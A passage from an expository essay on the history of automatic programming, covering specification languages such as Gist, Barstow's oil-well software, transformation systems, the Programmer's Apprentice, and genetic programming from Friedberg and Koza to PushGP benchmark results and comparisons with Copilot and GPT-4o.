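Balzer's group tried to get around this with Gist, a formal language that borrowed useful constructions from English. A Gist specification could refer to "the last message I received", or require that nobody get more than one copy of a message, without explaining how a program should keep track of this. Feather reports that people still found the specifications hard to understand. A colleague, Bill Swartout, wrote a tool that translated them back into English, and even experienced Gist users found errors by reading its output.

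Gist also made it harder to turn a specification into a program. The group had designed the language entirely for the person writing the specification, without allowing for how a machine would implement it. Feather acknowledged that this had made the gap between specification and program as wide as possible. According to Rich and Waters, Gist still had no complete compiler by 1992, although companies were selling compilers for two less ambitious languages, SETL and Refine.

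Incomplete specifications are a strong argument against a system that takes one description and then works alone, but a much weaker one against automatic programming in general, because human programmers also start from incomplete descriptions. They ask questions, show the customer an early version, and fill in the rest from what they know. In 1973 Balzer already counted acquiring and checking the specification as part of automatic programming, and by 1985 he also expected a person to help translate it into something a machine could compile.

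### Short descriptions depend on shared knowledge

A description can be short only if the listener can fill in what is missing. Rich and Waters describe a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager makes a vague request, an accountant turns it into detailed requirements, an analyst turns these into a technical specification, and a programmer writes the code. Along the way, the share of accounting knowledge falls and the share of programming knowledge rises, but someone who knows nothing about accounting never talks to someone who knows nothing about programming.

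David Barstow had a similar experience in the oil industry. He had written PECOS, the module of PSI that turned abstract algorithms into Lisp, and then moved to Schlumberger. Engineers there lower instruments into oil wells and use the readings to work out properties of the rock, such as how much of the space in it holds water rather than oil or gas. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984), he reported on the programs that did these calculations.

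The programs were 50 to 200 pages long. In a typical program, about a quarter of the code carried out the main calculation, which was usually a straightforward translation of known equations. The rest dealt with special situations, such as a result implying that the rock's pores were more than 100% full of water. Barstow concluded that the difficulty came from the large and changing body of knowledge about rocks and instruments that the programs drew on, rather than from designing algorithms. Most researchers in automatic programming were working on algorithm design.

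One of his worked examples shows why a system needs this knowledge built in instead of relying on the user to supply it. The task is to find the proportions of clay, silt, quartz and two kinds of water in a rock from four measurements. This gives seven equations with seven unknowns, so a system with only mathematical knowledge could solve them and write a program. But the program would be poor because two of the equations are rough approximations, which specialists know.

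A specialist would start with the solid part of the rock and use only the more reliable measurements. That leaves four equations, too few to solve for five unknowns. But silt is essentially ground-up quartz, and the two remaining instruments respond to both in the same way, so the specialist can treat them as one material, solve for four unknowns, and separate silt from quartz later by other means. These steps are not apparent from the original equations.

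Barstow's group had already built a system, called φ0, without this kind of knowledge. Users described a model of the rock with familiar diagrams and symbols, and φ0 solved the equations and wrote a program in seconds or minutes, work that took hours or days by hand. But φ0 never came into wide use, because it could handle only equations, and users often wanted to specify the order of steps or the conditions for doing them. Barstow wrote that special-purpose systems were almost useless outside their boundaries. He decided that a system for people who couldn't program would have to specialize in one subject and know it well. He had designed a more capable successor but hadn't yet tested it.

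In a footnote, Hall credits a stronger claim to Lou Steinberg, who had worked on a program that learned from chip designers. Steinberg held that understanding a specification much simpler than the program itself requires arbitrary knowledge of the real world. If this is right, a system would need something like general human knowledge before it could write programs from such specifications.

Hall summarizes Steinberg's view in one sentence, from a private conversation, and gives no evidence for it. The view is too strong as a general rule. Rich and Waters mention tools that write all the code to run a data-entry screen after a user draws it. The drawing is much simpler than the code, and the tools have no built-in knowledge of the world beyond screens and databases. Steinberg's view is more convincing for a general-purpose system, because its designers can't predict whether the next user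 will ask about payrolls or oil wells. In the 1980s, people had to enter knowledge of each subject by hand, whereas language models later acquired much of it from text.

### The search still needed an expert

Even with a good specification, a system still had to find a program that met it, and the methods of the 1970s had trouble with anything large. Rich and Waters wrote in 1992 that theorem provers still couldn't find the proofs needed for programs of realistic size, because there were too many ways to apply the rules at each step. They also noted that proof search does not favor efficient programs, so even a successful search might produce a program too inefficient to use.

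By then, most researchers had turned to transformation, the piece-by-piece rewriting that DEDALUS and PECOS had used. Rich and Waters work through one line of the octal function, which turns a list of digits into a number. For the digits 1, 2 and 4, it computes 1 × 64, 2 × 8 and 4 × 1, stores the three results in a list, and adds them to get 84.

The direct translation has two loops, one to build the list and one to add it up. Further rules merge the loops, so that the program no longer needs the list. The last important rule is a standard trick called Horner's rule, which avoids computing powers of 8. The program starts with 0, and for each digit multiplies the total so far by 8 and adds the digit:

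```
0 × 8 + 1 = 1
1 × 8 + 2 = 10
10 × 8 + 4 = 84
```

This is good code, but improving one line took at least eleven rule applications. Many of these only rearranged the program so that a more useful rule would fit. Other rules could have applied at almost every step, and some looked like improvements. For example, a faster way to compute each power of 8 would have sped up the program for the moment, but Horner's rule would no longer have matched it. A system that always took the best-looking next step could have ended up with a worse program.

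Feather had noticed a similar problem in larger specifications. The best way to implement one part may depend on how the system implements another, so choosing the best option for each part separately doesn't always give the best program.

Researchers usually dealt with this by asking the user which rule to apply. One of the better results was KIDS, which came out of the Air Force project and produced algorithms for problems with many possible combinations, such as scheduling. The user described the objects in the problem and the laws they obeyed, then chose a general strategy from a menu, such as dividing the problem into smaller ones or searching all the possibilities systematically. KIDS adapted the strategy to the problem and could then make the resulting program faster. Chase and Reubenstein judged that it met the project's early goals for this class of programs. But users had to be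 able to write a formal theory of their problem and recognize a suitable strategy, so KIDS was of little use to people who couldn't program.

Knowledge of the subject can also reduce the search. Specialists in oil wells first assume that the rock contains no light oil or gas, because these are uncommon and make the calculation much harder. They drop that assumption only if the answer looks implausible. Barstow pointed out that a program-writing system with this rule could replace one difficult problem with two simpler ones. The lack of such knowledge therefore made both specification and search harder, and it explains more of the decline than any other technical cause. Barstow's detailed evidence comes from a single industry, but Rich and Waters reached the same conclusion from more ordinary business software.

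### Was coding ever the difficult part?

Some critics thought that researchers had misunderstood their task. The software engineer David Parnas wrote in 1985 that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language", and he considered research on it to be simply research on how to implement such languages (quoted in Mohammadi, Ghardallou et al., 2023, *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*).

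This describes Fortran well, and much of the work on Gist and Refine too. Rich and Waters partly agreed. They expected people to go on writing, testing and maintaining the input to automatic systems, whether or not anyone called that input a program. Spreadsheets had let people get results without a programmer, but maintaining a complicated one for years was much like maintaining a program.

Parnas's definition fits DEDALUS less well. The specification for "lessall" gave only the condition that a number be less than every member of a list, and DEDALUS derived a recursive program from it. Parnas could reply that the specification was still written in a formal language and that DEDALUS was just an unusual compiler. But then his definition would cover any system that accepts a description, and we would learn nothing from it about how hard such systems are to build. It better explains why the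 field seemed to disappear, since people stopped calling its successes automatic programming, as they had with compilers.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, made a more practical argument in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He thought that deciding exactly what software should do and designing it was harder than putting the design into code. Removing all the coding work can't make programmers ten times as productive unless it takes up more than nine-tenths of the total. If it takes up half, removing it only doubles their output.

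Barstow's findings support Brooks on where the difficulty lies. But Brooks's argument doesn't explain why sponsors would lose interest, because doubling software productivity would have been very valuable. Green and colleagues reported an estimate by the US Defense Department's Software Initiative that it would save the department $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year. They thought that better languages and management had so far only about doubled software productivity, while hardware had improved a thousandfold.

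### Money, expert systems and the AI slump

Another explanation is that money and talented people went elsewhere. In the early 1980s, Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence, and other governments hurried to keep up. Many researchers hoped that programmers would soon state the facts of a problem in a logical language such as Prolog and let the computer find the answer. Mohammadi and colleagues write that most of these claims had not come true by the end of the decade, and that interest and funding fell.

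They give no figures for this fall, and its timing doesn't fit an early decline. Green, Balzer and their co-authors gave up full automation in 1983, when enthusiasm for artificial intelligence was still growing. The Defense Department's research agency, the National Science Foundation and the Air Force funded Feather's work at about that time. Budget cuts did end an early project-management contract for the Air Force's assistant, but a later contract resumed the work.

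Expert systems also overlapped with automatic programming, so they were not simply a rival that took the field's people away. The Air Force's assistant was meant to work from stored expert knowledge, and its designers listed expert systems among the subjects of their report. Some researchers had therefore moved into the fashionable area without giving up their interest in programming. The slump at the end of the decade probably made the technical disappointments harder to recover from, but it came too late to have caused them.

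Code reuse, a different approach, ran into one of the same obstacles in the 1990s. Governments set up collections of free software components, hoping that programmers would reuse them instead of writing new code. Mohammadi and colleagues say that hardly anyone did. One reason was that the component and the programmer's needs both involve so many details that an exact match is unlikely. Reuse worked mainly when a company planned for it within one kind of product, which is close to Barstow's conclusion about automatic programming.

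### From automatic programmer to apprentice

Rich and Waters argued that nobody could yet build a fully automatic system that ordinary users could talk to and that worked for every subject. Each research group had given up one of these three goals. Those developing more abstract programming languages gave up on users who couldn't program, and those building tools for a single business or industry gave up generality. Others, including Rich and Waters, gave up full automation and built assistants.

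The Programmer's Apprentice project began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1970s, a decade before the supposed decline. So some researchers had preferred an assistant from the start, and the others joined them later. *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)* (Shrobe, Katz and Davis, 2015) describes the aim as something like a knowledgeable junior colleague, which would take over routine coding, catch mistakes and ask about unusual choices so that it could remember the reasons for them when someone changed the program years later.

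The project's main idea was that programmers mostly combine familiar patterns, which Rich and Waters called clichés, rather than working from first principles. One cliché is to go through a series of numbers and use only the positive ones. Programmers need it in many programs, but they can't easily store it as a separate piece of code because it is usually one condition inside a loop that does other things. The researchers therefore represented clichés as diagrams of how data and control pass between steps, independent of any programming language.

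This made some useful tools possible, such as a program that could identify the clichés in existing code and an editor that let programmers build new code out of them. But clichés cover only the routine parts of a program. For anything new, the system had to fall back on proof or transformation, with the difficulties those methods already had. Shrobe, one of the project's founders, and his co-authors say that the system never became a practical assistant and that the original idea was wildly optimistic.

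Their 2015 prototype shows some of what they had wanted. A user draws a camera connected to a disk drive. The apprentice reports a mismatch, because the camera produces a grid of pixels and the disk accepts a string of bytes. The user asks for a converter, and the apprentice assembles one from clichés for stepping through grids and lists. It asks whether to go along the rows or down the columns, and when the user chooses rows, it asks why and stores the answer. This is impressive for a system with so little built-in knowledge, but the prototype demonstrated only one short conversation, and its developers thought that a full apprentice might still be as speculative as it had been in the 1970s.

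The Air Force's assistant was meant to go further by recording every step from the specification to the finished program. Programmers normally maintain software by patching the final code, which is hard because earlier optimizations have spread each decision across many parts of it. With a complete record, they could change the specification instead and have the machine repeat the old steps, adjusting only those that no longer worked.

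The 1983 plan included a small amount of self-improvement. In the last stage of development, some parts of the assistant might invent new concepts to improve their own performance, and the part that wrote code might discover new optimizations. Most of the progress by 1992 was in much earlier stages, where the assistant drew simple conclusions or carried out steps that a person had chosen. Chase and Reubenstein described the last stage more modestly, as building tools to help collect knowledge about a subject. The project had kept its funding for most of a decade, but it had almost dropped the goal of a system that could extend its own abilities.

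### Was genetic programming the only strong survivor?

Hall wrote in 2007 that genetic programming was the only strong remnant of automatic programming. KIDS and Refine had continued Green's line of work into the 1990s, but other approaches also survived, and some were closer to the original idea of searching for a program that meets a specification.

Inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, continued the work on learning from examples. An inductive logic programming system takes examples and background facts, and looks for logical rules that explain the examples. Given some family relationships and a few cases of grandparents, it can infer that a grandparent is a parent of a parent. Since the rules are themselves a program in a language like Prolog, finding them is a fairly pure form of automatic programming.

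In Sketch, which Armando Solar-Lezama and his colleagues presented in 2006, the programmer does more of the work, writing most of a program but leaving holes in the difficult places. Sketch searches for values to fill them, starting with values that work for a few inputs. A checker then looks for an input on which the resulting program fails. If it finds one, Sketch adds it to the inputs and tries again. Each failure rules out many candidates, so Sketch can often finish after testing only a tiny part of the search space.

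These two lines of work show that Hall was wrong to say "only". His claim is easier to defend if "strong" means a method that tries to write whole programs on any subject without a person supplying the structure. Inductive logic programming worked best on small sets of rules, and a Sketch user had to know roughly what the finished program would look like.

Hall may have been right about 2007, but later systems show that the field had not reached a dead end. Microsoft added FlashFill to Excel in 2013. A user with a column of full names can type the first surname beside it, and FlashFill writes a small program to extract the rest. Rich and Waters had dismissed programming by example for realistic programs in general, but thought it might work in a narrow area where the possible programs were already very restricted, as they are in FlashFill. DreamCoder, in 2020, also started from examples,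 and by adding to its own library it achieved some of the self-improvement that people had once hoped automatic programming would bring.

Omohundro (2007) was much more hopeful than Hall. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, given less than two months after Hall's paper appeared, he concluded that people should not be writing software at all. By one standard estimate, a million-line program would take 142 people three years, or about nine working lines per person per day. He also recalled about 30 lines of code that fifteen researchers and students had examined over six months before anyone noticed a serious error.

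Omohundro wanted a system that would take a precise statement of the problem, the expected kinds of input and a description of the hardware, and produce a fast program with a proof that it was correct. If the system also had a formal description of its own code, it could use the same methods to improve itself. It would monitor itself as it ran and put more effort into whichever part would benefit most. He said that no such system existed, but that he knew of at least five groups trying to build one.

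His plan starts with a precise specification, which Balzer, Barstow, and Rich and Waters had found so hard to get. This is less of a problem when a system is only making its own code faster, because the existing code already specifies what the new version must do. The system can compare the two versions without knowing anything about accounting or oil wells. But a new ability has no old version to compare with, so someone, or the system itself, must still work out what the new code should do.

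## How does genetic programming work, and what has it produced?

Genetic programming needs much less hand-entered knowledge than DEDALUS, PECOS and the oil-well programs did. The system makes random changes to programs, runs them and keeps the ones that score well, so the user supplies only some building blocks and a way to score the results. Turing proposed something similar in 1950, with a human experimenter doing the scoring. An early attempt to automate the whole process did worse than chance.

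### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer called Herman. Herman ran programs of 64 instructions. One task was to compute the AND of two stored bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The system ran a program, checked the answer, and recorded which instruction had been in each of the 64 places. Over many trials, it increasingly used in each place the instruction that had appeared there most often in successful runs.

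The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times as long as trying random programs would have. *Some experiments in machine learning*, a 1959 conference paper, put the number of failures before the first success at several hundred thousand. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was as close to his ultimate goals as the man who found that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

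Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, blamed the way the machine assigned credit. An instruction that stores a result is useful only if earlier instructions have computed the right thing, so its record in other programs is weak evidence of its worth. Minsky argued that credit should go to groups of instructions that work together. The machine also changed only one instruction at a time, and these steps were too small to get it from a bad program to a good one.

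In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried several improvements and reported that scoring individual instructions could help, because machines with the scoring did better than machines without it. But even the improved machine did slightly worse than chance, so its advantage over the unscored machine was not much of an achievement. Minsky replied that the changes had helped only by making the search more random, and this seems right.

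Friedberg and colleagues had more success when they split a problem into parts and solved the easier parts first. *Some experiments in machine learning* estimated that, without credit for partial solutions, a task combining two of Friedberg's simple ones might take a million hours of computer time.

### Breeding trees instead of lists

In the 1960s and 1970s, John Holland at the University of Michigan developed genetic algorithms, which breed solutions to a problem by combining parts of good ones. The solutions were usually strings of a fixed length, a format that suits a list of settings better than a program. If a system cuts two ordinary programs at random points and joins the pieces, the result usually won't run.

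In 1985, Nichael Cramer represented programs as trees. Each branch is a complete expression, so a system can replace it with a branch from another program and the result still runs. Cramer used this method to search for programs that multiply two numbers.

John Koza, a former student at Michigan, developed the idea much further. Langdon (2023) recounts in *Jaws 30* that Koza had made a fortune from a secure way of printing scratch-off lottery tickets before he returned to research in 1987. From 1989 he published a series of papers applying one method to problems that other researchers had solved with separate, specialized programs. By 1992 his team had applied it to 81 problems, and he described the method in a book of more than 800 pages. Langdon writes that the idea of evolving a program had seemed ludicrous until then, because everyone who learns to program finds out how much damage a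 misplaced semicolon can do.

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists what the user must provide: the inputs and constants, the operations that can combine them, the fitness function, settings such as the number of programs, and a rule for when to stop. The system then works as follows:

1. Create a population of random program trees.
2. Run every program and score it with the fitness function.
3. Choose parents, favouring programs with better scores.
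4. Make new programs from them. Crossover exchanges branches between two parents, mutation replaces a branch with a random one, and some programs pass through unchanged.
5. Replace the old population with the new one and return to step 2, until a program is good enough or time runs out.

Some researchers have tried to evolve the breeding procedure too.

### One generation by hand

The octal problem from earlier is small enough to show a whole generation. The target is a formula that turns 17 into 15, 20 into 16 and 21 into 17, built from the digits *a* and *b*, the constant 8, addition and multiplication. A formula's score is the total of its errors on the three examples, so a perfect formula scores 0.

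Suppose the first random population has four formulas:

| Formula | Output for 17 | Output for 20 | Output for 21 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8 + *b* | 15 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| B: 8 × *a* | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| C: *a* × *b* | 7 | 0 | 2 | 39 |
| D: *a* + *b* | 8 | 2 | 3 | 35 |

A common way to choose parents is tournament selection, in which the system picks a few programs at random and takes the best of them. With tournaments of two, suppose A beats C and B beats D. Crossover then picks a random point in each parent. Here it picks the 8 in A and the top of B, which means the whole tree:

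```
 A:    +            B:    ×            child:    +
      / \                / \                    / \
     8   b              8   a                  ×   b

/ \

8   a
```

The child is 8 × *a* + *b*, the correct formula. The second child gets the other half of the exchange and consists only of the number 8. To complete the new population, the system copies B unchanged and also makes a mutated copy in which *b* replaces *a*:

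| Formula | How the system made it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × *a* + *b* | crossover | 0 |
| 8 | crossover | 24 |
| 8 × *a* | copy | 8 |
| 8 × *b* | mutation | 66 |

The average score was 24.5 in both generations. Most of the changes were useless or harmful, but the search succeeded because one was good.

This was lucky, because A and B each have three points where crossover can cut, and only one of the nine combinations gives the right formula. Another gives (8 + *b*) × *a*, which looks almost perfect, with a score of 1. But all eight ways to change a single symbol in it make it worse, with a score of 13 at best. If copies of this formula took over the population, small mutations would not improve it. Systems therefore need large, varied populations.

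Buontempo (2021), in *Teach Your Computer to Program Itself*, describes a more realistic run on FizzBuzz, a common interview question in which a program counts to 100 but replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The fitness function counted how many of eight tests a program passed. With a population of 4,000 and a limit of 75 generations, the system found a correct program in several minutes.

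That program was a tree of 81 nodes, though 13 would have been enough with the same building blocks. Much of the rest did nothing, such as a test whose two outcomes were the same. Researchers call this bloat. Writing the program by hand would have been much quicker. The system never found the numbers 3, 5 and 15, so Buontempo had to give the final version ready-made tests for divisibility by each of them. Its building blocks also included the words "Fizz", "Buzz" and "FizzBuzz".

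### Circuits and antennas

Koza's best-known results are designs for electrical circuits. His system bred programs that built a circuit from a bare wire by adding components, splitting connections and setting values. *Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits Using Genetic Programming* (2013) notes that this let the number of components, their values and the connections between them all evolve together. A simulator then tested each circuit, and the fitness function measured how far its behaviour was from what the user wanted.

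One target was a filter that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. One run produced the ladder-shaped design that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917, although the system had no example filter to imitate. Koza's group ran this problem on 64 processors with a population of 640,000, so fifty generations required simulating 32 million circuits. The group later built a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors.

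By 2003 Koza had counted 36 results from genetic programming that he called human-competitive. Twenty-one of them repeated or infringed earlier patents, and he considered two more to be new inventions that deserved patents. The following year he started the Humies, an annual prize for human-competitive results. *Human-Competitive Awards 2018* (Langdon, 2018) lists some of the prize's eight criteria. A result can qualify if it was patented in the past, if it equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem whose solutions people have kept improving, or if it performs competitively in a regulated contest with people or programs written by people.

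Reinventing a filter from 1917 meets the first criterion without improving on anything an engineer could buy in 2003, so Langdon is too generous in saying that such work is better than human by definition. The result is still impressive, because a system given no textbook knowledge of filters found a design that had once been worth patenting.

An antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched in 2006, is better evidence of practical value. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved small programs that extended and turned a piece of wire, producing an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team evolved a new antenna in about a month, and the new one flew on the mission. Researchers still design hardware this way. For example, *ECLIPSE* (2026) describes a software library for evolving scientific instruments.

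Circuits and antennas suit genetic programming unusually well. A filter with a slightly wrong design still works to some extent, so the simulator can give partial credit at almost every step. Each evolved program also had to build only one object, whereas ordinary software has to give the right answer for every possible input.

### Homework problems

Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published the first Program Synthesis Benchmark suite, PSB1, in 2015 to measure progress on ordinary software. Its 29 problems come from introductory textbooks and programming competitions, and *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes them as about right for a beginner. One problem is to add up the character codes in a piece of text and turn the total into a single check character, which takes about six lines of Python. In 2021, Helmuth and Peter Kelly published PSB2, which has 25 somewhat harder problems.

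The system receives only examples of inputs and correct outputs. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 54 papers that used PSB1 and found reported solutions to 26 of the 29 problems. The 26 include any problem solved by even one run in any of the papers, and researchers typically make 100 runs per problem.

Hernandez, Saini and colleagues give more informative figures for PSB2 in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025). They tested PushGP, a widely used system that evolves programs in a language designed for the purpose. Each run had a population of 1,000 programs, lasted up to 1,200 generations and used 200 examples. A run succeeded only if its program got all 200 examples and 2,000 new ones right.

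PushGP solved 17 of the 25 problems at least once in 100 runs, but its success rate varied greatly:

| Problem | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 82 |
| Substitution Cipher | 77 |
| Middle Character | 75 |
| Find Pair | 19 |
| Greatest common divisor | 14 |
| Camel Case | 1 |
| Spin Words | 0 |

PushGP solved 17 of the 25 problems, but only five of those had a success rate above half, and six had a rate of 3% or less. At a rate of 1%, a user needs about 100 runs on average to find a solution, which can mean testing 120 million programs. PushGP never solved the other eight problems, including Spin Words, which requires a program that reverses every word of five or more letters in a sentence. A beginner could write this program in a few lines.

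PushGP did better with more examples. It solved 14 problems when given 50 examples instead of 200. Needing so many examples is a practical drawback, because writing 200 by hand usually takes longer than writing the program.

### Choosing parents one test at a time

PushGP owed some of its success to lexicase selection, a way of choosing parents that Spector and his colleagues developed. Tournament selection adds all of a program's errors into one score, which hides what the program is good at. In the octal population, B has the best total, so a tournament among all four formulas would always choose B as a parent and never A, even though A contains the "+ *b*" that B lacks.

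Lexicase selection uses the examples one at a time, in a new random order for each parent. It keeps only the programs that do best on the first example, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one program is left. If the example with input 17 comes first, A wins immediately because it is the only formula with no error. If either of the others comes first, B wins. A becomes a parent a third of the time, so the population keeps both necessary parts.

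According to Hernandez and colleagues, Helmuth and Spector solved 13 of the PSB2 problems with ordinary lexicase selection and 17 with a version that tests programs on a different random sample of the examples in each generation. Testing on fewer examples takes less computation, so the same amount of computing allows more generations.

This sampling may matter as much as lexicase selection itself, at least for some problems. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on seven datasets, where the task was to find a formula that fits the data. Without sampling, tournament selection did clearly worse than a form of lexicase on two of the three artificial datasets, and its programs grew up to four times as large. When both methods used a random tenth of the examples in each generation, they performed about equally well, and tournament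 selection was much faster. But lexicase may still have an advantage on PSB2, because many programming problems don't give partial credit for close answers, as formula fitting does.

### The comparison with Copilot, and results since

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on a language model, appeared in 2021. Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, gave it the English descriptions of the benchmark problems and allowed it about ten suggestions for each. They compared its results with the best in the genetic programming literature:

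| | Copilot | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|
| PSB1 (29 problems) | 24 | 25 |
| PSB2 (25 problems) | 15 | 17 |

The PSB1 figure for genetic programming is for each of its two most successful families of systems, which together solved 26.

The two methods solved similar numbers of problems, but Copilot was more useful. It answered in seconds, and its first suggestion was correct on 14 of the PSB1 problems. Genetic programming could take days, and its code was often bloated and hard to read. Genetic programming solved six PSB2 problems that Copilot did not, but it succeeded on each in fewer than 10% of runs.

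Copilot had its own advantage, since it had probably seen some of these problems during training. When Sobania and colleagues typed the first five words of one description, Copilot filled in the rest with a similar problem. But it also correctly followed every change they made to the check-character problem, so it wasn't only repeating memorized answers.

In their 2025 study, Hernandez and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving PushGP and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same examples and no description. PushGP solved 17 problems and GPT-4o solved 15. When also given a description, GPT-4o solved 18, usually with a much higher success rate than PushGP. GPT-4o is now well behind the best language models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how genetic programming would do against those.

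PushGP's result is a more useful measure of genetic programming itself. It solved 17 of the 25 problems in 2025, the same number the literature had reported in 2021. Each year's list of solved problems includes one that the other lacks, so only one problem was newly solved in those four years. By 2026 some researchers were combining genetic programming with language models. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026) does this to design circuits, and *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) does it to choose how parents are selected.

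Genetic programming never became an everyday tool for programmers. An article in The Conversation blames researchers for studying simplified problems that businesses don't recognize, such as planning delivery routes along straight lines. It also says that evolved programs are hard to explain and the systems are hard to set up. The low success rates on beginners' exercises seem a more basic obstacle.

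### Editing software that already works

Genetic improvement avoids much of this difficulty by starting with a program that people have written. The system deletes, copies and moves lines of that program, then keeps versions that still pass the tests and run faster or use less memory. The original program also supplies the correct outputs for the tests, so nobody has to write hundreds of examples by hand.

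Genetic programming works partly because ordinary software is less fragile than it looks. Langdon points out that a system can easily be limited to changes that follow the programming language's grammar. If the changed program compiles, it often runs and gives an answer that the system can score.

In one of the most successful cases, Langdon and Mark Harman worked on Bowtie2, a program of about 50,000 lines that matches short pieces of DNA to their place in a genome. Their system changed only a few lines, and the new version ran 70 times as fast on average on their test data, with slightly better matches. The gain depended on specializing Bowtie2 for one kind of DNA data, so users with other data couldn't expect the same speed. No genetic programming system has come close to writing a program of Bowtie2's size from scratch.

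Genetic programming has also been used to fix bugs automatically. Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and their colleagues showed in 2009 that it could repair faults in real software, and in 2012 they reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs at a cost of about $8 each. They counted a bug as fixed if the program passed its tests. When Zichao Qi and colleagues examined the repairs in 2015, they found that only two of the 55 were correct. Most of the others had the same effect as deleting the part of the program causing trouble.

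## Does genetic programming meet the same limit?

Hall wrote that genetic programming has "exactly the same search-limited ceiling on complexity" as AM and EURISKO. The low success rates on beginners' exercises suggest some kind of ceiling. It is harder to tell whether the cause is the same, because AM and genetic programming search in quite different ways.

### Has anyone evolved a substantial program?

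As an April Fools' joke in 2016, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, posted on social media that Google was laying off programmers and would develop most of its future software by evolving neural networks. A few journalists believed him and asked for interviews. He then tried to find out why nobody develops software this way, found no definitive answer, and wrote a review of the subject.

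Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, found no nontrivial program that a system had evolved without human help or an existing version to start from. He counted a program as nontrivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. He classed the field's prize-winning results as optimization rather than programming, and quoted a 2009 review by Woodward and Bai that found no evolved program with more than two nested loops. Some leading researchers in genetic programming also accept that most of the field's successes have not come from automatic programming.

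This standard excludes the faster version of Bowtie2, because people wrote the original, but it fairly tests whether evolution can replace a programmer. Later results don't contradict Yampolskiy either, since most of the exercises PushGP had solved by 2025 would take a professional only a few minutes. Hall was therefore right that there is a ceiling, and it is low, at least for ordinary software.

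Yampolskiy considered ten possible reasons and rejected several, such as the difficulty of specifying what a program should do, because human programmers manage despite them. He thought the most likely reason was a lack of computing power. One estimate he quotes puts the number of living cells at about 10^31, each copying a million DNA bases roughly every million seconds. Over three billion years that comes to 10^48 copied bases, or about 10^50 operations when the rest of the cell's chemistry is included. The same estimate puts the world's computers at 10^20 operations a second, so they would need more than 10^22 years to perform as many.

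This is a good argument against replaying the whole history of life on a computer. It is a much weaker explanation of why PushGP can't reverse the long words in a sentence, since that should take far fewer resources than producing human beings did.

Yampolskiy's conclusion gives another reason, that working programs are too isolated from each other for a search to reach them by small improvements. He had set this idea aside earlier in the review because he thought it would mean that the accepted explanation of the origin of species was wrong too. But that doesn't follow, since DNA and programs may respond very differently to small changes. The difference between the two reasons matters because more computing power would help a search that is making slow progress, but would do little for one that has no way to measure its progress.

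### Scores that give no direction

Richard Dawkins wrote a well-known program that turns 28 random characters into a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". It makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the line, and repeats. According to *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, this takes about 43 rounds, whereas typing whole lines at random would take far longer than the lifetime of the universe. If the score were pass-or-fail, every copy short of the full line would score the same, and selection would be no better than chance.

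Yampolskiy made fun of a 2017 system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi" and about six million to evolve one that prints "I love all humans". He suggested "Brute Forcing Strings" as a better title for the work. This is a little unfair, because the second message is 15 characters longer. With 27 possible characters, a blind search would have taken roughly 10^21 times as long, but AI Programmer took only about a thousand times as many generations. However, it needed the complete message in advance to score its attempts, as Dawkins's program did.

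People usually want a program because they don't already have its output, so the score has to come from tests. These scores can be misleading. If the target program must report whether a list is in order, and half of the test lists are, a program that always answers "yes" passes half of the tests. A program that is correct except for one faulty instruction may crash on all of them and score zero. Selection will then keep the useless program and discard the one that needed only one edit.

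AM did not have this problem, because it had no target. It could keep any concept that its heuristics rated as interesting, including the intermediate concepts that led to prime numbers. EURISKO had a goal in Traveller, but its simulated battles showed how badly a fleet had lost as well as which side won. Uninformative scores are therefore an important limit on genetic programming, but they are not what stopped AM.

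### Programs that grow without improving

Evolved programs also tend to fill up with useless code, as the FizzBuzz program did. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let this bloat continue for up to 100,000 generations. The task was a simple function with six inputs, two of which determine which of the other four becomes the output.

In a typical run, all 500 programs in the population were perfect by generation 312, but they kept growing. In the longest runs, some passed 100 million nodes. Where Langdon measured the code that could affect the output, it typically stayed at a few hundred nodes around the top of the tree.

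This happens because useless code protects useful code. If a program has 500 working nodes out of 1,000, about half of random cuts will hit a working node. If it has 500 out of a million, only one cut in 2,000 will. The children of a padded program are therefore more likely to be as good as their parent, and selection removes the damaged children of shorter programs. In one run, 90% of the damaged children had inherited the top of their tree from a parent of below-average size.

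Padding is easy to make, because code of any size has no effect when it is joined by AND to an expression that is always false. In the 500 generations after the population became perfect, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code inside an expression whose value never varied.

Langdon's programs had already solved their problem, so his runs show how bloat arises, but they don't prove that it stops a search from succeeding. But on an unsolved problem, the same protection would waste most of the system's computation, because nearly every new program would behave exactly like its parent. Langdon also found some evidence that bloat eventually limits itself. Once a program is so large that its children are almost never damaged, selection only weakly favors larger programs.

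### Changes that never reach the output

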